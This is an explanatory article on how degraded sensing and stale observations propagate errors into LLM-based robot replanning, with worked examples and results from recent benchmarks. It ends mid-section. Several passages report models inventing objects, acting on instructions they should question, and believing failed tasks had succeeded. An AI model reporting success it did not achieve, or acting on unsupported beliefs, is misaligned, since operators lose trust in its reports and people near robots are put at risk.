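# Error propagation in LLM-based replanning for cyber-physical systems under degraded sensing

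## What is LLM-based replanning, and what is degraded sensing?

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on physical equipment, such as a robot, a vehicle or a chemical plant. To reach a goal, the system needs a plan, a sequence of actions that leads there from the present situation. For decades, a search program computed that plan from a hand-written model of the task. Many recent systems instead use a large language model (LLM) to choose the high-level actions, which conventional controllers then execute. Some of these models take images as well as text and are called vision-language models (VLMs). In LLM-based replanning, the model writes a new plan while the system is already acting. Under degraded sensing, the sensor data are noisy, biased, late, missing, occluded or wrongly labelled. Degraded sensing can affect every new plan, including one meant to correct the previous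 one, because the model works from a description that the same sensors supply.

Suppose someone tells a one-armed mobile robot to move a cup from a table to a shelf while people walk about the room. Earlier in the day a trolley knocked the robot's camera, and nobody has noticed that every position the software computes from the images has been a few centimetres off since then.

### Once round the loop

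The loop starts with raw measurements from the camera, the wheels and the joints of the arm. Perception software turns them into a state estimate, which is a computed description of the world and the robot, such as the cup's coordinates and whether the gripper is open. Another program then converts the estimate into a form a language model can use. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model receives short statements such as on(object, table_1) and at(robot, location). The paper's indoor robot collects the data for statements about objects only when its arm moves the camera into a fixed observing posture over a table. Those statements can go out of date between observations, so the prompt instructs the model to treat them as a snapshot.

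The LLM planner combines this description with the user's instruction and a list of permitted actions. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the same task as the cup example. A user asks the robot to put "that thing" on the high shelf, and the model identifies which object and shelf the user means before breaking the task into steps. A plan for the cup might be to drive to the table, look, pick up the cup, drive to the shelf and place the cup. The plan contains no joint angles; for "pick up the cup", a skill controller chooses a grasp, computes a collision-free motion and moves the arm.

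The skill then attempts the physical action and returns a short message (success, failure, perhaps "unreachable pose"), the sensors deliver new data, and the loop begins again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI* that an attempted action is not proof of a completed one. A gripper can close without a cup in it, and if the system records "cup held" only because the command was sent, every later step will rely on a false record.

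Some systems give the model an image instead of text. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) distinguishes two common arrangements. In the first, a vision-language model (VLM) maps the image directly to a list of actions. In the second, the VLM only labels statements about the scene as true or false, and a classical planner uses those labels to choose the actions. An engineer can check the labels for errors in the second arrangement, but in the first, what the model took to be true about the scene may never be written down.

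### What sets off a new plan

The older alternative is to plan once. Bian and colleagues note that classical task planning generally assumes a finite, deterministic problem with a fixed goal. If a visitor moves the cup after the plan is made, a robot following that plan will still close its gripper where the cup was, then go to the shelf with the gripper empty.

Fast feedback control is at the other extreme. A controller compares the measured position with the desired one many times a second and corrects the difference, without reconsidering the goal. Gao and colleagues describe a manipulation system in which a slow component issues stretches of motion once or twice a second and a fast one adjusts them using touch 24 times a second. A language model may need seconds to deliberate, so local control follows a cup that slides, while the planner deals with a cup that has fallen over, which may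 call for a different skill or a new intermediate goal.

Four kinds of event commonly trigger replanning. The simplest is a reported failure. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a system that, when an action fails verification, discards the remaining actions and generates new ones from the updated scene, while keeping the progress it has already verified.

A new observation can also contradict the plan when no action has failed. In *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that opens a container and finds an object nobody mentioned. The robot opened the container successfully, but its plan may now be incomplete. For example, it needs to move a phone only if the phone is lying where a mug has to go. Their system therefore checks the discovery against the remaining plan before calling the model, and lets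 unaffected actions continue while the model generates a correction.

In some designs, the age of an observation is enough to trigger replanning. In *Ego2World* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a kitchen benchmark, the agent replans when it has gone more than a set number of steps without observing an object it needs, and it looks again before proceeding. The humanoid robot in *Cybo-Waiter* (2026) replans when a subtask is blocked or has failed, or when its position estimates are uncertain or inconsistent. It can first try simpler remedies, such as changing its viewpoint or pausing for a better image.

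The last trigger is a timer, which calls the planner at a fixed interval of seconds or actions, regardless of what has happened. Gao and colleagues are sceptical that periodic calls help in themselves, since replanning is useful only if the feedback changes later decisions. *MoMaStage* (2026) describes a compromise in which checks on the robot's own body run continuously, but the language model replans only when an outcome has invalidated the rest of the plan.

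A trigger also has to arrive in time. The robots of Lima and colleagues check for outside events between actions, so a battery warning that comes early in a long drive isn't handled until the drive is over. If a person steps in front of such a robot, the low-level controller has to respond. Every trigger except the timer also depends on the system noticing something. With the knocked camera, there is little to notice before the first grasp, because each image is consistent with the one before.

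### Partial observability and belief

Partial observability means that the sensors reveal only part of the relevant information. A closed cabinet looks the same whether or not there is a bowl inside. Azran and colleagues represent this with an observation model, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each true arrangement of the world. Noise, occlusion and a limited field of view all widen the range of possible observations. Because one observation cannot determine the true arrangement, the system has to carry information forward from earlier observations.

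What it carries forward is a belief: whatever the planner takes to be true when it chooses an action. The belief can differ from the state estimate, and both can differ from the world. In general form the update is

b' = f(b, action, observation)

where b is the old belief and b' the new one. If the belief is a set of probabilities over possible states s, probability theory supplies the function:

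b'(s') ∝ P(observation | s') × Σₛ P(s' | s, action) b(s)

The sum on the right updates the old belief to account for the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Suppose the robot's grasps succeed nine times in ten, so that after a grasp, a robot relying on the command alone would put the probability of a held cup at 0.9. A sensor in the gripper then reads "empty", which it does 95% of the time when the gripper is empty and 5% of the time when it is full. The two products are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for "held" and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for "not held", so the probability of a held cup drops to 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32.

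LLM planners differ in how explicitly they define the belief and its update. Azran and colleagues take the probabilities that the VLM assigns to the words "true" and "false" for each statement and combine them over successive images. If the most likely answer is "null", the belief does not change. Cheng and colleagues' agent keeps a graph of objects and places, in which each entry has a source, a confidence and the step of its last observation. In simpler systems, the belief consists of the prompt's contents and the model's interpretation of them. The function f is then the language model itself, and there is no stated assumption about how reliable an observation is.

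For quantities such as positions, engineers often compute the update with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the new position from the old estimate and the commanded motion, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. The size of the shift depends on covariances, which describe the expected error in each quantity (its variance) and how the errors in each pair of quantities vary together. Suppose the predicted position of the robot has a typical error of 4 cm (variance 16), the measurement has one of 2 cm (variance 4), and the two disagree by 10 cm. The measurement gets a weight of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8, so the estimate moves by 8 cm and its variance falls to 3.2, a typical error of about 1.8 cm. These figures cover only the errors included in the engineer's model, and the standard filter is designed for measurement errors that average to zero. The errors from a knocked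 camera don't. Over 25 measurements of a stationary cup, a random error of 2 cm per measurement shrinks to 0.4 cm, so the filter reports a typical error of 0.4 cm even though its estimate is several centimetres from the cup.

### The kinds of degraded sensing

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. For a planner, a fault's duration matters at least as much as its origin. A transient fault is gone at the next reading, a persistent fault affects every reading until someone repairs it or the software compensates for it, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) gives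 an example of each: electromagnetic interference flips one bit of sensor data, an overheated processor stays damaged, and a lidar connection fails only at certain temperatures.

| Kind | What happens to the data | One physical cause | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scatter around the true value | A lidar's light detector ages and loses sensitivity | Each deviation is transient; the raised noise level is persistent |
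| Bias | Readings err in the same direction | A knock or vibration shifts the camera | Persistent |
| Delay | Readings describe an earlier moment | An overloaded processor holds up the images | Transient; persistent if two sensors' clocks disagree |
| Dropped frames | Some readings never arrive | Vibration loosens a connector | Transient each time, but apt to return |
| Occlusion | Something hides the object | A person walks between camera and cup | Transient; mud on the lens persists until someone cleans it |
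| Wrong identity | A real object gets the wrong label | Another object half hides the cup, so that it resembles a bowl | Transient, unless the label enters a memory |

A temporary mistake about an object's identity becomes lasting once the system stores the wrong label. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that searched its stored captions for a soda machine and drove to a water fountain, because an earlier caption had recorded the fountain as a "silver machine". A clear new image of the fountain would have helped only if something had prompted the robot to check the old caption against it.

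### Fault, error, failure and hallucination

Engineers need to distinguish "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. The shifted camera is a fault, and the wrong coordinates for the cup are an error, which is latent as long as nothing detects it. The failure occurs when the gripper closes on air beside the cup.

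Many errors never get that far. The wrong part of the state may not matter for the task (a three-centimetre error in a cup's position makes no difference to someone who only asks whether there is a cup on the table), or a later reading may overwrite it. Redundancy, whether deliberate or accidental, can also absorb an error. For example, a gripper may happen to open wider than the cup requires. Designers add protection with runtime monitors, which test the running system against stated rules, and digital twins, which are simulations that track a particular machine through its live data. However, both may depend on the sensors that have gone wrong.

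The chain also continues upwards. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes how the failure of one component becomes a fault for the next. If the grasping skill misses the cup and reports the miss, the planner receives correct information. If it reports success, the planner's state now contains an error, "cup held", and the planner will send the robot to the shelf. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe a case involving a planner that was not a language model. After a collision, a self-driving taxi in San Francisco misclassified its situation, began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, and dragged a pedestrian.

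A language model can also add false beliefs when the sensors work properly. The word "hallucination" is ambiguous here. Nascimento and colleagues apply it to any false perception that reaches a vehicle's control software. In their example, an insect was on a camera lens, and the software built a surround view in which a giant fly blocked the scene. In work on language models, the word usually has a narrower meaning, which is a statement or plan element that the model's observations do not support. Under that definition the fly is a sensing error, since a planner that stops for it is following its input. Azran and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the camera works but the VLM misreads the image. A radio stands behind a robot's empty gripper, and the VLM concludes that the robot is holding a book. The robot goes to the bookshelf and detects the mistake there.

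The two need different repairs. Straightening the knocked camera corrects the cup's coordinates but does not remove the imaginary book. The two are harder to tell apart when a single VLM both labels the scene and writes the plan. A wrong "holding the book" might then come from a poor image or from the model's prior about what household robots carry, and the output alone is often not enough to determine which.

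## How does a sensing error get into the plan?

Suppose the robot with the knocked camera has put the cup on the shelf and checks its work. The centre of a cup standing there should be 120 cm above the floor. The shifted camera makes everything look 4 cm lower, so the perception software computes 116 cm. Code compares 116 with 120, finds the difference too large, and writes "the cup is not on the shelf" into the prompt. The gripper is empty, so the model infers that the cup has fallen and plans a search of the floor. That plan is sensible given the prompt, but the comparison had turned a small measurement error into a false statement before the language model ran.

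### From a number to a statement

Systems commonly compare measurements with fixed thresholds to decide how objects are related. *REFLECT* (2023), an early system in which an LLM explains a robot's failures, treats two objects as touching when their measured surfaces are within 5 cm. *Text2Motion* (2023) treats an object as held when its height exceeds a set value, so if the camera overestimated height by enough, an object on the table would count as held. *GALA* (2026), a language model for arranging objects, learns from instructions whose underlying labels come from similar rules, with thresholds of 5 cm for contact and 50 cm for "next to".

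A true-or-false statement discards the distance from the threshold. With a 3 cm threshold, a cup that measures 3.1 cm too low and a cup on the floor both produce the statement that the cup is not on the shelf. Suppose the camera is unbiased, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the only other place the cup could be is a ledge 10 cm below the shelf. A reading 3.1 cm low is then about 115 times as likely if the cup is on the shelf as if it is on the ledge. Starting from even odds, a planner with the reading and the error model should assign a 99% probability to the cup being on the shelf, but a planner that receives only the statement starts from the premise that it is not.

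Many robots keep their statements in a scene graph, a network whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations such as "on". *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) reports that information about uncertainty is lost between the geometric map and the scene graph above it. The map holds a covariance for each position, but in many systems the objects in the graph do not inherit it, and planners then treat the graph's contents as either true or false. The review found no general method for calculating the certainty of an "on" relation from the uncertainty of the two objects' positions. *Probabilistic Scene Graphs* (2026) proposes keeping a probability distribution over possible graphs instead of a single graph.

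Such a method would also need to account for which errors the two positions share. If the software measures the cup and the shelf in the same image, the knocked camera shifts both by nearly the same amount, and most of the error cancels when the software subtracts one height from the other. The error does not cancel in the example above, because the expected 120 cm comes from a map stored before the knock.

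When a VLM labels the scene directly, the answer format can hide the model's uncertainty. The prompt in *Seeing is Believing* (2025) tells the model to answer "yes" or "no" and never "unknown". The system compensates by asking two questions, such as whether a bowl is known to be empty and whether it is known not to be empty. If the model cannot determine which is true, it should answer "no" to both, which signals that the planner needs another observation.

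### The threshold, worked through

How often does a rule like this produce a false statement? Say that a cup counts as "on the shelf" if its measured height is within 3 cm of the expected height, and that it really is on the shelf. The measurement differs from the expected height by b + e, where b is a constant bias and e is random noise with standard deviation σ. The statement is wrong whenever b + e falls outside the range from −3 to 3. For noise that follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution,

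P(wrong) = 1 − [Φ((3 − b)/σ) − Φ((−3 − b)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 2 cm and no bias, this gives 1 − [Φ(1.5) − Φ(−1.5)], or about 13%. A bias of 4 cm (in either direction) changes it to 1 − [Φ(−0.5) − Φ(−3.5)], about 69%.

Averaging n frames with independent noise divides σ by √n, so averaging four frames reduces it to 1 cm.

| Bias | One frame | Average of 4 frames | Average of 16 frames |
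|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% wrong | 0.3% | Practically 0% |
| 2 cm | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 cm | 69% | 84% | 98% |

Averaging, like the Kalman filter, reduces the scatter but not the bias. With a biased camera, noise sometimes pushes a reading back inside the 3 cm band and gives the right answer by luck, and averaging makes this less likely. Whether averaging helps depends on which side of the threshold the bias lies. An engineer who tests the software with a well-calibrated camera will see the error rate fall from 13% to 0.3% and may reasonably conclude that averaging works. After the knock, the same code makes the robot more consistently wrong, and if the robot checks again, it will usually get the same false answer.

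The 0.3% figure is optimistic because it assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Giberna and colleagues point out that neural networks that estimate depth from single images make biased errors that are correlated over time. If the errors in each pair of the four frames have a correlation of 0.5, the averaged statement is still wrong about 6% of the time. The chance of an error also grows with the number of statements in a description. If each prompt contains ten independent statements, each wrong 13% of the time, about three prompts in four contain at least one false statement.

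*PRISM* (Lim, Sun et al., 2026) compared scattered and systematic errors in the object list given to an LLM planner. With a correct list of visible objects, GPT-5.2 completed 74% of 45 simulated household tasks. Deleting 20% of the objects at random lowered this to 72%, and deleting 40% lowered it to 64%. When a VLM identified the objects from the images, success was 62%, and the agent used almost twice as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as with the correct list. *PRISM* attributes the drop to the VLM's tendency to miss the objects that mattered most, such as the refrigerator when the task was to fill a container. This is plausible, but 62% and 64% differ by about one task in 45, so the success rates alone cannot show that systematic errors are worse than heavy random loss.

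### How far a disturbance travels

Some distorted inputs never affect the plan. The most detailed measurements of where the distortion fades come from a planner that is not a language model. *Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) studied a learned world model, a neural network that encodes images in compressed form and predicts how that encoding will change after a series of actions. The planner generates candidate action sequences, predicts the result of each, and favours those whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. The main task involved moving a drawer in simulation. Lee and Zhang ran the same 50 tasks with clean images and under each of ten degradations, so every degraded run had a clean counterpart.

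Five of the degradations altered the image: low light, overexposure, motion blur, a masked patch, and water drops on the lens. The other five altered the timing of the frames. The planner works from a short history of frames, labeled here A, B, and C, with C the latest. Lee and Zhang dropped each new frame with 40% probability, replaced B with A, replaced C with B, or delayed the whole history by five or ten steps.

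They then measured the effect at four stages:

- **Representation:** how far the degradation shifted the encoding, in units of the change that one normal step of motion causes.
- **Prediction:** what fraction of that shift remained after the model had predicted forward with identical actions.
- **Planning:** how the planner, using degraded images, ranked the action sequence that had come first with clean images, out of the same 300 candidates.
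- **Outcome:** whether the robot completed the task.

| Degradation | Fraction of the shift left after prediction | Median rank of the clean winner |
|---|---|---|
| Low light | 0.054 | 1 |
| Overexposure | 0.083 | 1 |
| Water drops | 0.097 | 2 |
| Random frame loss | 0.045 | 1 |
| Earlier frame replaced | 0.037 | 1 |
| Latest frame replaced | 0.571 | 19 |
| Delay of 5 steps | 0.326 | 32 |
| Delay of 10 steps | 0.705 | 89.5 |

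Low light and overexposure changed the encoding substantially, by 1.4 and 2.2 normal steps, but most of the change faded before the planner made its choice. Replacing a single frame changed the encoding by only 0.79 steps, whether the frame was B or C. The effect of replacing B, an older frame, almost disappeared in prediction, but more than half of the effect of replacing C, the latest frame, remained and pushed the clean winner down to a median rank of 19. Random frame loss had a mild effect partly because, although a dropped frame entered the planner's history in 46 of the 50 tasks, it was the latest frame in only 21. Older frames still mattered somewhat, since replacing B moved the clean winner out of first place in 22 tasks.

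Lee and Zhang also restored only the latest frame of a delayed history. The planner's decision moved closer to the clean one in 7 of 10 cases, but the median distance between the first actions shrank by only 17%.

The task outcomes are much harder to interpret. The robot succeeded in 60% of tasks with clean images, 52% in low light, 50% with overexposure, and 66% with each of the two delays, even though the delays disrupted the planner's ranking most. Every paired 95% confidence interval for the change in success included zero, so 50 tasks were too few to show whether the sensing errors did harm. Different action sequences may also reach the same goal, and replanning may make up for a poor early choice, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

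Not all world models resist low light. Lee and Zhang tested another model on a second task, moving a cube, using 15 cases that it had solved with clean images. In low light, 85% of the shift remained after prediction, and the model solved only 2 of the 15. The ten-step delay persisted through prediction in both models.

None of these numbers carry over to an LLM planner, which has different stages, such as an object detector, a threshold and a prompt. But the size of a disturbance at the sensor is probably a poor guide to its effect on an LLM planner's plan too. The shelf rule is an extreme case, since an error of 2.9 cm disappears at the comparison and an error of 3.1 cm reverses the statement.

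### The age of an observation

A delayed frame can be perfectly sharp and still mislead, because it shows where things were. If an object moves at constant speed v, the planner's position for it is wrong by

positional error = v × (sensing delay + inference delay)

by the time the model finishes. The sensing delay is the time from capturing the image to delivering the description, and the inference delay is the time the model takes to produce a plan. Any further wait before the action takes effect has to be added. For this reason *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations report the age of the observation behind each action, from its capture to the moment the action takes effect.

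In *LISN* (2025), a navigation system for robots among people, the VLM took about 7.1 seconds per response and the fast controller about 5 milliseconds. If sensing adds a delay of 0.1 seconds and a person walks at 1.4 metres per second, then by the time the VLM responds, the person is 1.4 × 7.2, or about 10 metres, from where the image showed them. For the controller, the error is 1.4 × 0.105, or about 15 cm. Nearly all of that comes from the sensing delay, so a faster camera pipeline would reduce it far more than a faster controller would.

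Prediction reduces the error if the motion is regular. If a planner's estimate of the person's speed is accurate to within 0.2 metres per second, extrapolating over 7.2 seconds gives a position error of up to about 1.4 metres. This holds only while the person keeps walking straight ahead.

Delay can also cause a bias that averaging does not remove. A cup on a conveyor moving at 10 cm per second, seen 0.4 seconds late, always appears 4 cm behind its true position. Averaging its position over the last four frames, taken 0.1 seconds apart, adds another 0.15 seconds of delay and 1.5 cm of error.

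Even short delays matter in precise work. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and an instruction directly into short runs of motor commands and so act as both planner and controller. In one simulated task, the robot had to set a bowl down within about 3 cm of the centre of a plate moving at 10 cm per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. With nearly stationary targets, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points.

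The plate moves 1 cm in 100 milliseconds, so displacement alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The arm in this test also stopped while the model computed, and these pauses made it fall behind the plate. When the arm kept moving and the model computed continuously, each new image affected the arm's motion sooner. With a 50-millisecond delay and a plate speed of 12.5 cm per second, this arrangement succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 51.5% for a robot that had no inference delay but acted on each image for five steps. How often the system uses new images can therefore matter more than how long one computation takes.

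### Slow planners and fast controllers

Large models are too slow to close these gaps on their own. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, reports that a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needs tens of seconds per call when it writes a robot's actions as code, and the scene may change in that time. Small models can keep up but plan poorly, so designers combine the two. In a common arrangement the review describes, a VLM interprets the task 7 to 10 times a second while a small network issues commands 120 to 200 times a second. *TypeGo* (2026) runs several LLM planners at different levels of detail and adds a reflex layer for quick reactions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes experiments in which Astra was the slow part of such a system, directing a humanoid robot whose locomotion controller ran at high frequency.

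The division of labour between planner and controller protects the robot from some stale information. A fast controller can steer around a person whom the planner last saw ten metres away, but it cannot tell that the person has taken the cup, so it will still steer the robot safely to the empty table. The text passed between the layers also leaves out information, such as the age of the image behind an instruction to pick up the cup. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* notes that people can read and correct a written subtask, but that text conveys little about an object's exact position and orientation, and nothing about contact or timing.

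Even the robot's own position goes out of date during planning. The humanoid in *HIPC* (2026) replans its motion twice a second and follows the result with a controller that runs 50 times a second. It keeps following the old plan while the planner computes, so by the time the new plan is ready, it has moved past the state it was in when planning began. The system therefore predicts where the robot will be at the handover and plans from there. This works because the system has the robot's own commands, but it has no comparable information about a pedestrian's next step.

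Reports of success and failure become outdated in the same way. *RA-RT* (2026) points out that when skills keep running while the planner computes, the planner's delay determines which execution reports have arrived when it decides. A planner may thus choose the next step before receiving the report that the previous grasp failed. It also matters whether the robot holds still, continues its last command or retreats to a safe position during the delay. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* observes that designers rarely specify this.

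### Reasoning while the world moves

Most tests of language-model agents don't show any of this, because the simulation pauses until the model answers. Since 2025, several groups have run tests in which the simulation keeps running while the model works.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) tested agents in three simple video games that advanced one step each time the agent generated a fixed number of tokens. An agent that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. In one game, a snake kept moving while the agent planned its route, and the finished plan steered it into a wall. The score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.58, for an agent that ran a slow reasoning process alongside a fast one. The fast process could read the slow one's unfinished notes and the latest state of the game.

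In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents*, the slow process still worked from observations that were not updated while it reasoned. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play two games, one of them Snake, and inserted new observations into its context as it reasoned. A version trained only in paused games lost at least 97% of its reward under the highest time pressure. On the Snake tasks used in training, at 200 tokens per step, that version earned a reward of 0.16. Training in a running game raised the reward to 0.56, and adding observations during reasoning raised it to 0.94. At 100 tokens per step, adding observations barely helped (0.54 to 0.57) until training also increased the time pressure gradually, which raised the reward to 0.90, so new observations apparently help only if the agent has learned to use them in the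 time available.

These were games on a grid. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) used a setting closer to robotics, a simulated city in which eight VLMs steered an agent past pedestrians, vehicles and hazards. In the most crowded setting, the agents reached their destination about as often when the world kept running during reasoning (94.1%) as when it was paused (91.3%). But with the world running, collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per episode, and the share of episodes that ended at the destination without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

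The twelvefold increase in collisions overstates the effect of stale plans. About 34 of the 41 collisions happened while the model was still deciding, so they reflect exposure to moving traffic more than a wrong belief about it. Collisions during the agent's own actions roughly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.4, which is a better measure of the effect of acting on old images. Even that comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed between the two modes.

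When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, while collisions during reasoning rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The decisions may have improved a little, but the agents were exposed to collisions for much longer while making them.

Delay explains only some of current models' failures on real-time tasks. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of 54 tasks with moving scenes in real time, and only 23 with the world paused. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 29.8% of real-time tasks even when the world was paused for it.

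### Stale frames in a closed loop

In all of these tests, the world moved by itself, but *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) shows that old images can also ruin a task when nothing moves unless the robot moves it. The benchmark covers 40 simulated manipulation tasks and tests three VLA models and three world-action models, which also learn to predict future states. In one set of tests, the researchers delayed, froze or replayed the images from one camera while the other camera remained current. Success rates fell from 92.5–98.8% under normal conditions to 16.6–34.5%. Stale images from the wrist camera lowered success more than stale images from the external camera in five of the six models.

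Missing information was often less harmful than outdated information. When the researchers masked the target object, the models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of trials, probably because they had learned where such objects usually stand. Brief blackouts or bursts of visual noise left success at 68% to 86%. Losing one camera for the entire task was about as harmful as outdated information, with success between 10% and 29%. Software can easily detect a black image, but a stale image looks normal, so software can detect its age only by checking a reliable timestamp or comparing the image with the robot's own movements.

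The benchmark's 200 trials on a real robot arm included a milder test, in which the external camera lagged by one replanning cycle. In a pick-and-place task, the VLA model π0.5 went from 10 successes in 10 trials to 2, and the world-action model LaWAM went from 8 to 3. In a shorter task that only required moving a box sideways, π0.5 still succeeded every time. LaWAM dropped from 8 successes to 4, but with so few trials that drop could be due to chance. An old image can cause failure at more points in a task with several stages, since the arm has to be in the right place for the grasp, the transport and the placement.

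## Why do language models believe false things about the scene?

Suppose a technician has straightened the robot's camera, every image now arrives on time, and the planner's prompt correctly lists a table, a cup, a shelf and an empty gripper. The language model can still form a false belief about the scene in at least four ways.

| Error | What the robot's software reports | What the planner takes to be true |
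|---|---|---|
| Inventing an object | There is a table, a cup and a shelf | There is also a tray to carry the cup on |
| Assuming that an action worked | The arm has received the grasp command | The gripper holds the cup |
| Ignoring a new observation | The gripper is empty | The gripper still holds the cup |
| Inventing a cause for a failure | The grasp failed | The cup is too slippery to hold |

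Invented objects are the easiest false beliefs to recognise, but probably not the most common. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of LLM planning, classified the errors that immediately stop a plan. Most occurred because models failed to account for the agent's physical limits, for example by having it reach for an egg while already holding a bowl. Models also failed to track the states of objects and containers, and only occasionally invented an item. The mix of errors was similar for every model tested.

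### Inventing an object

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provoked this error by making the user's instruction conflict with the scene. Each model received an instruction and a text description of the scene that listed every object with its current and possible states. The model had to turn the instruction into formal goals, such as "the book is on the shelf", that another program would use to make a plan.

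The researchers created the conflict in four ways. They had GPT-4o add absent objects to the instruction, such as telling the robot to use the washing machine "near the dishwasher" in a home with no dishwasher. They deleted an object that the task needed from the scene description. They renamed the objects in the scene, calling the washing machine a "washer", for example. They also replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one that contained nothing the task needed. They tested 12 models on the resulting 2,574 prompts, 1,596 from the household simulator VirtualHome and 978 from another simulator called BEHAVIOR.

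Their main measure was the number of objects that a model named but the scene did not contain, divided by all the objects it named. An output with four objects, one of them absent, scores 25%. These are some of the VirtualHome results:

| Model | Original prompts | Absent object in instruction | Needed object deleted | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
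| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

This table also counts errors that are not false beliefs, such as writing "washing machine" where the scene has "washer". Claude's 31.0% is probably largely made up of these naming slips, which would still cause errors in a program that expects exact names. In another case, an instruction warned the robot not to bump into a printer that did not exist, and a model included not touching the printer as a goal, which is harmless.

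The unrelated scenes are a cleaner test, but even there, assuming that an unlisted object exists can be reasonable. People rarely ask a robot to load a washing machine they don't own, so a robot that has seen only one room could reasonably infer that the machine is in another. The mistake is to write the goal as if the machine were on the list, because nothing then marks it as an assumption for the next program.

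Plans that used only the listed objects were not always sensible either. Chakraborty and colleagues examined outputs for unrelated scenes that contained no invented object, where the right response was still to decline or return no goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 74% of these outputs and Llama-3.3-70B in 19%. Other outputs used the available objects in strange ways, such as turning on the shower in place of the missing washing machine. Naming the absent objects and asking for a revision helped some models more than others. In unrelated scenes, Llama-3-8B's rate of inventing objects fell from 38.5% to 17.2%, while that of Gemma-2-9B, another small model, fell only from 52.6% to 38.2%.

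Newer models also often accept instructions they should question. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested six mostly recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robots. It paired 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or query. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or queried 39.0% of the time, and the robotics model 16.5%. When the instruction named an absent object ("give me the rubber duck"), the models declined 41.3% of the time on average. When it fitted several objects equally well, they declined only 2.6% of the time.

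An LLM then sorted GPT-5.4's failures. In 964 of them, GPT-5.4 had arbitrarily picked one of several possible targets, in 430 it had invented a target, and in 134 it had assumed an object's state without evidence. In another 287 responses, it proposed searching for the object and then continued as if the search had succeeded. Searching would be sensible in a real room, so the only mistake in that plan is assuming that the search succeeded.

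Yeke and colleagues also found that models declined far more often when the prompt included a policy presenting declining as a valid response. The rate rose from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 18.2% to 90.8% for the robotics model. The models could apparently recognise most of the bad instructions, but by default they acted anyway. However, the benchmark contains only instructions that a robot should decline, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The result does not show how many good instructions the models would also decline with the new prompt.

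### Assuming that an action worked

A planner often has to predict what an action will do, and it can mistake the prediction for the outcome. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from a simulated household. The agent tries to take a bottle of soap from a bin. The model predicts "You pick up the soapbottle 2", but the simulator returns "Nothing happens." The model had relevant memories of similar pickups, but they did not show whether this command could work.

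Such an assumption can last until the end of the task. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared simulated robot agents' beliefs about their success with the simulator's state. Every model that failed a trial sometimes believed it had succeeded, and DeepSeek V3.1 believed so in all its trials. Claude failed no trials, so the experiment does not show whether it would have recognised a failure.

### Ignoring a new observation

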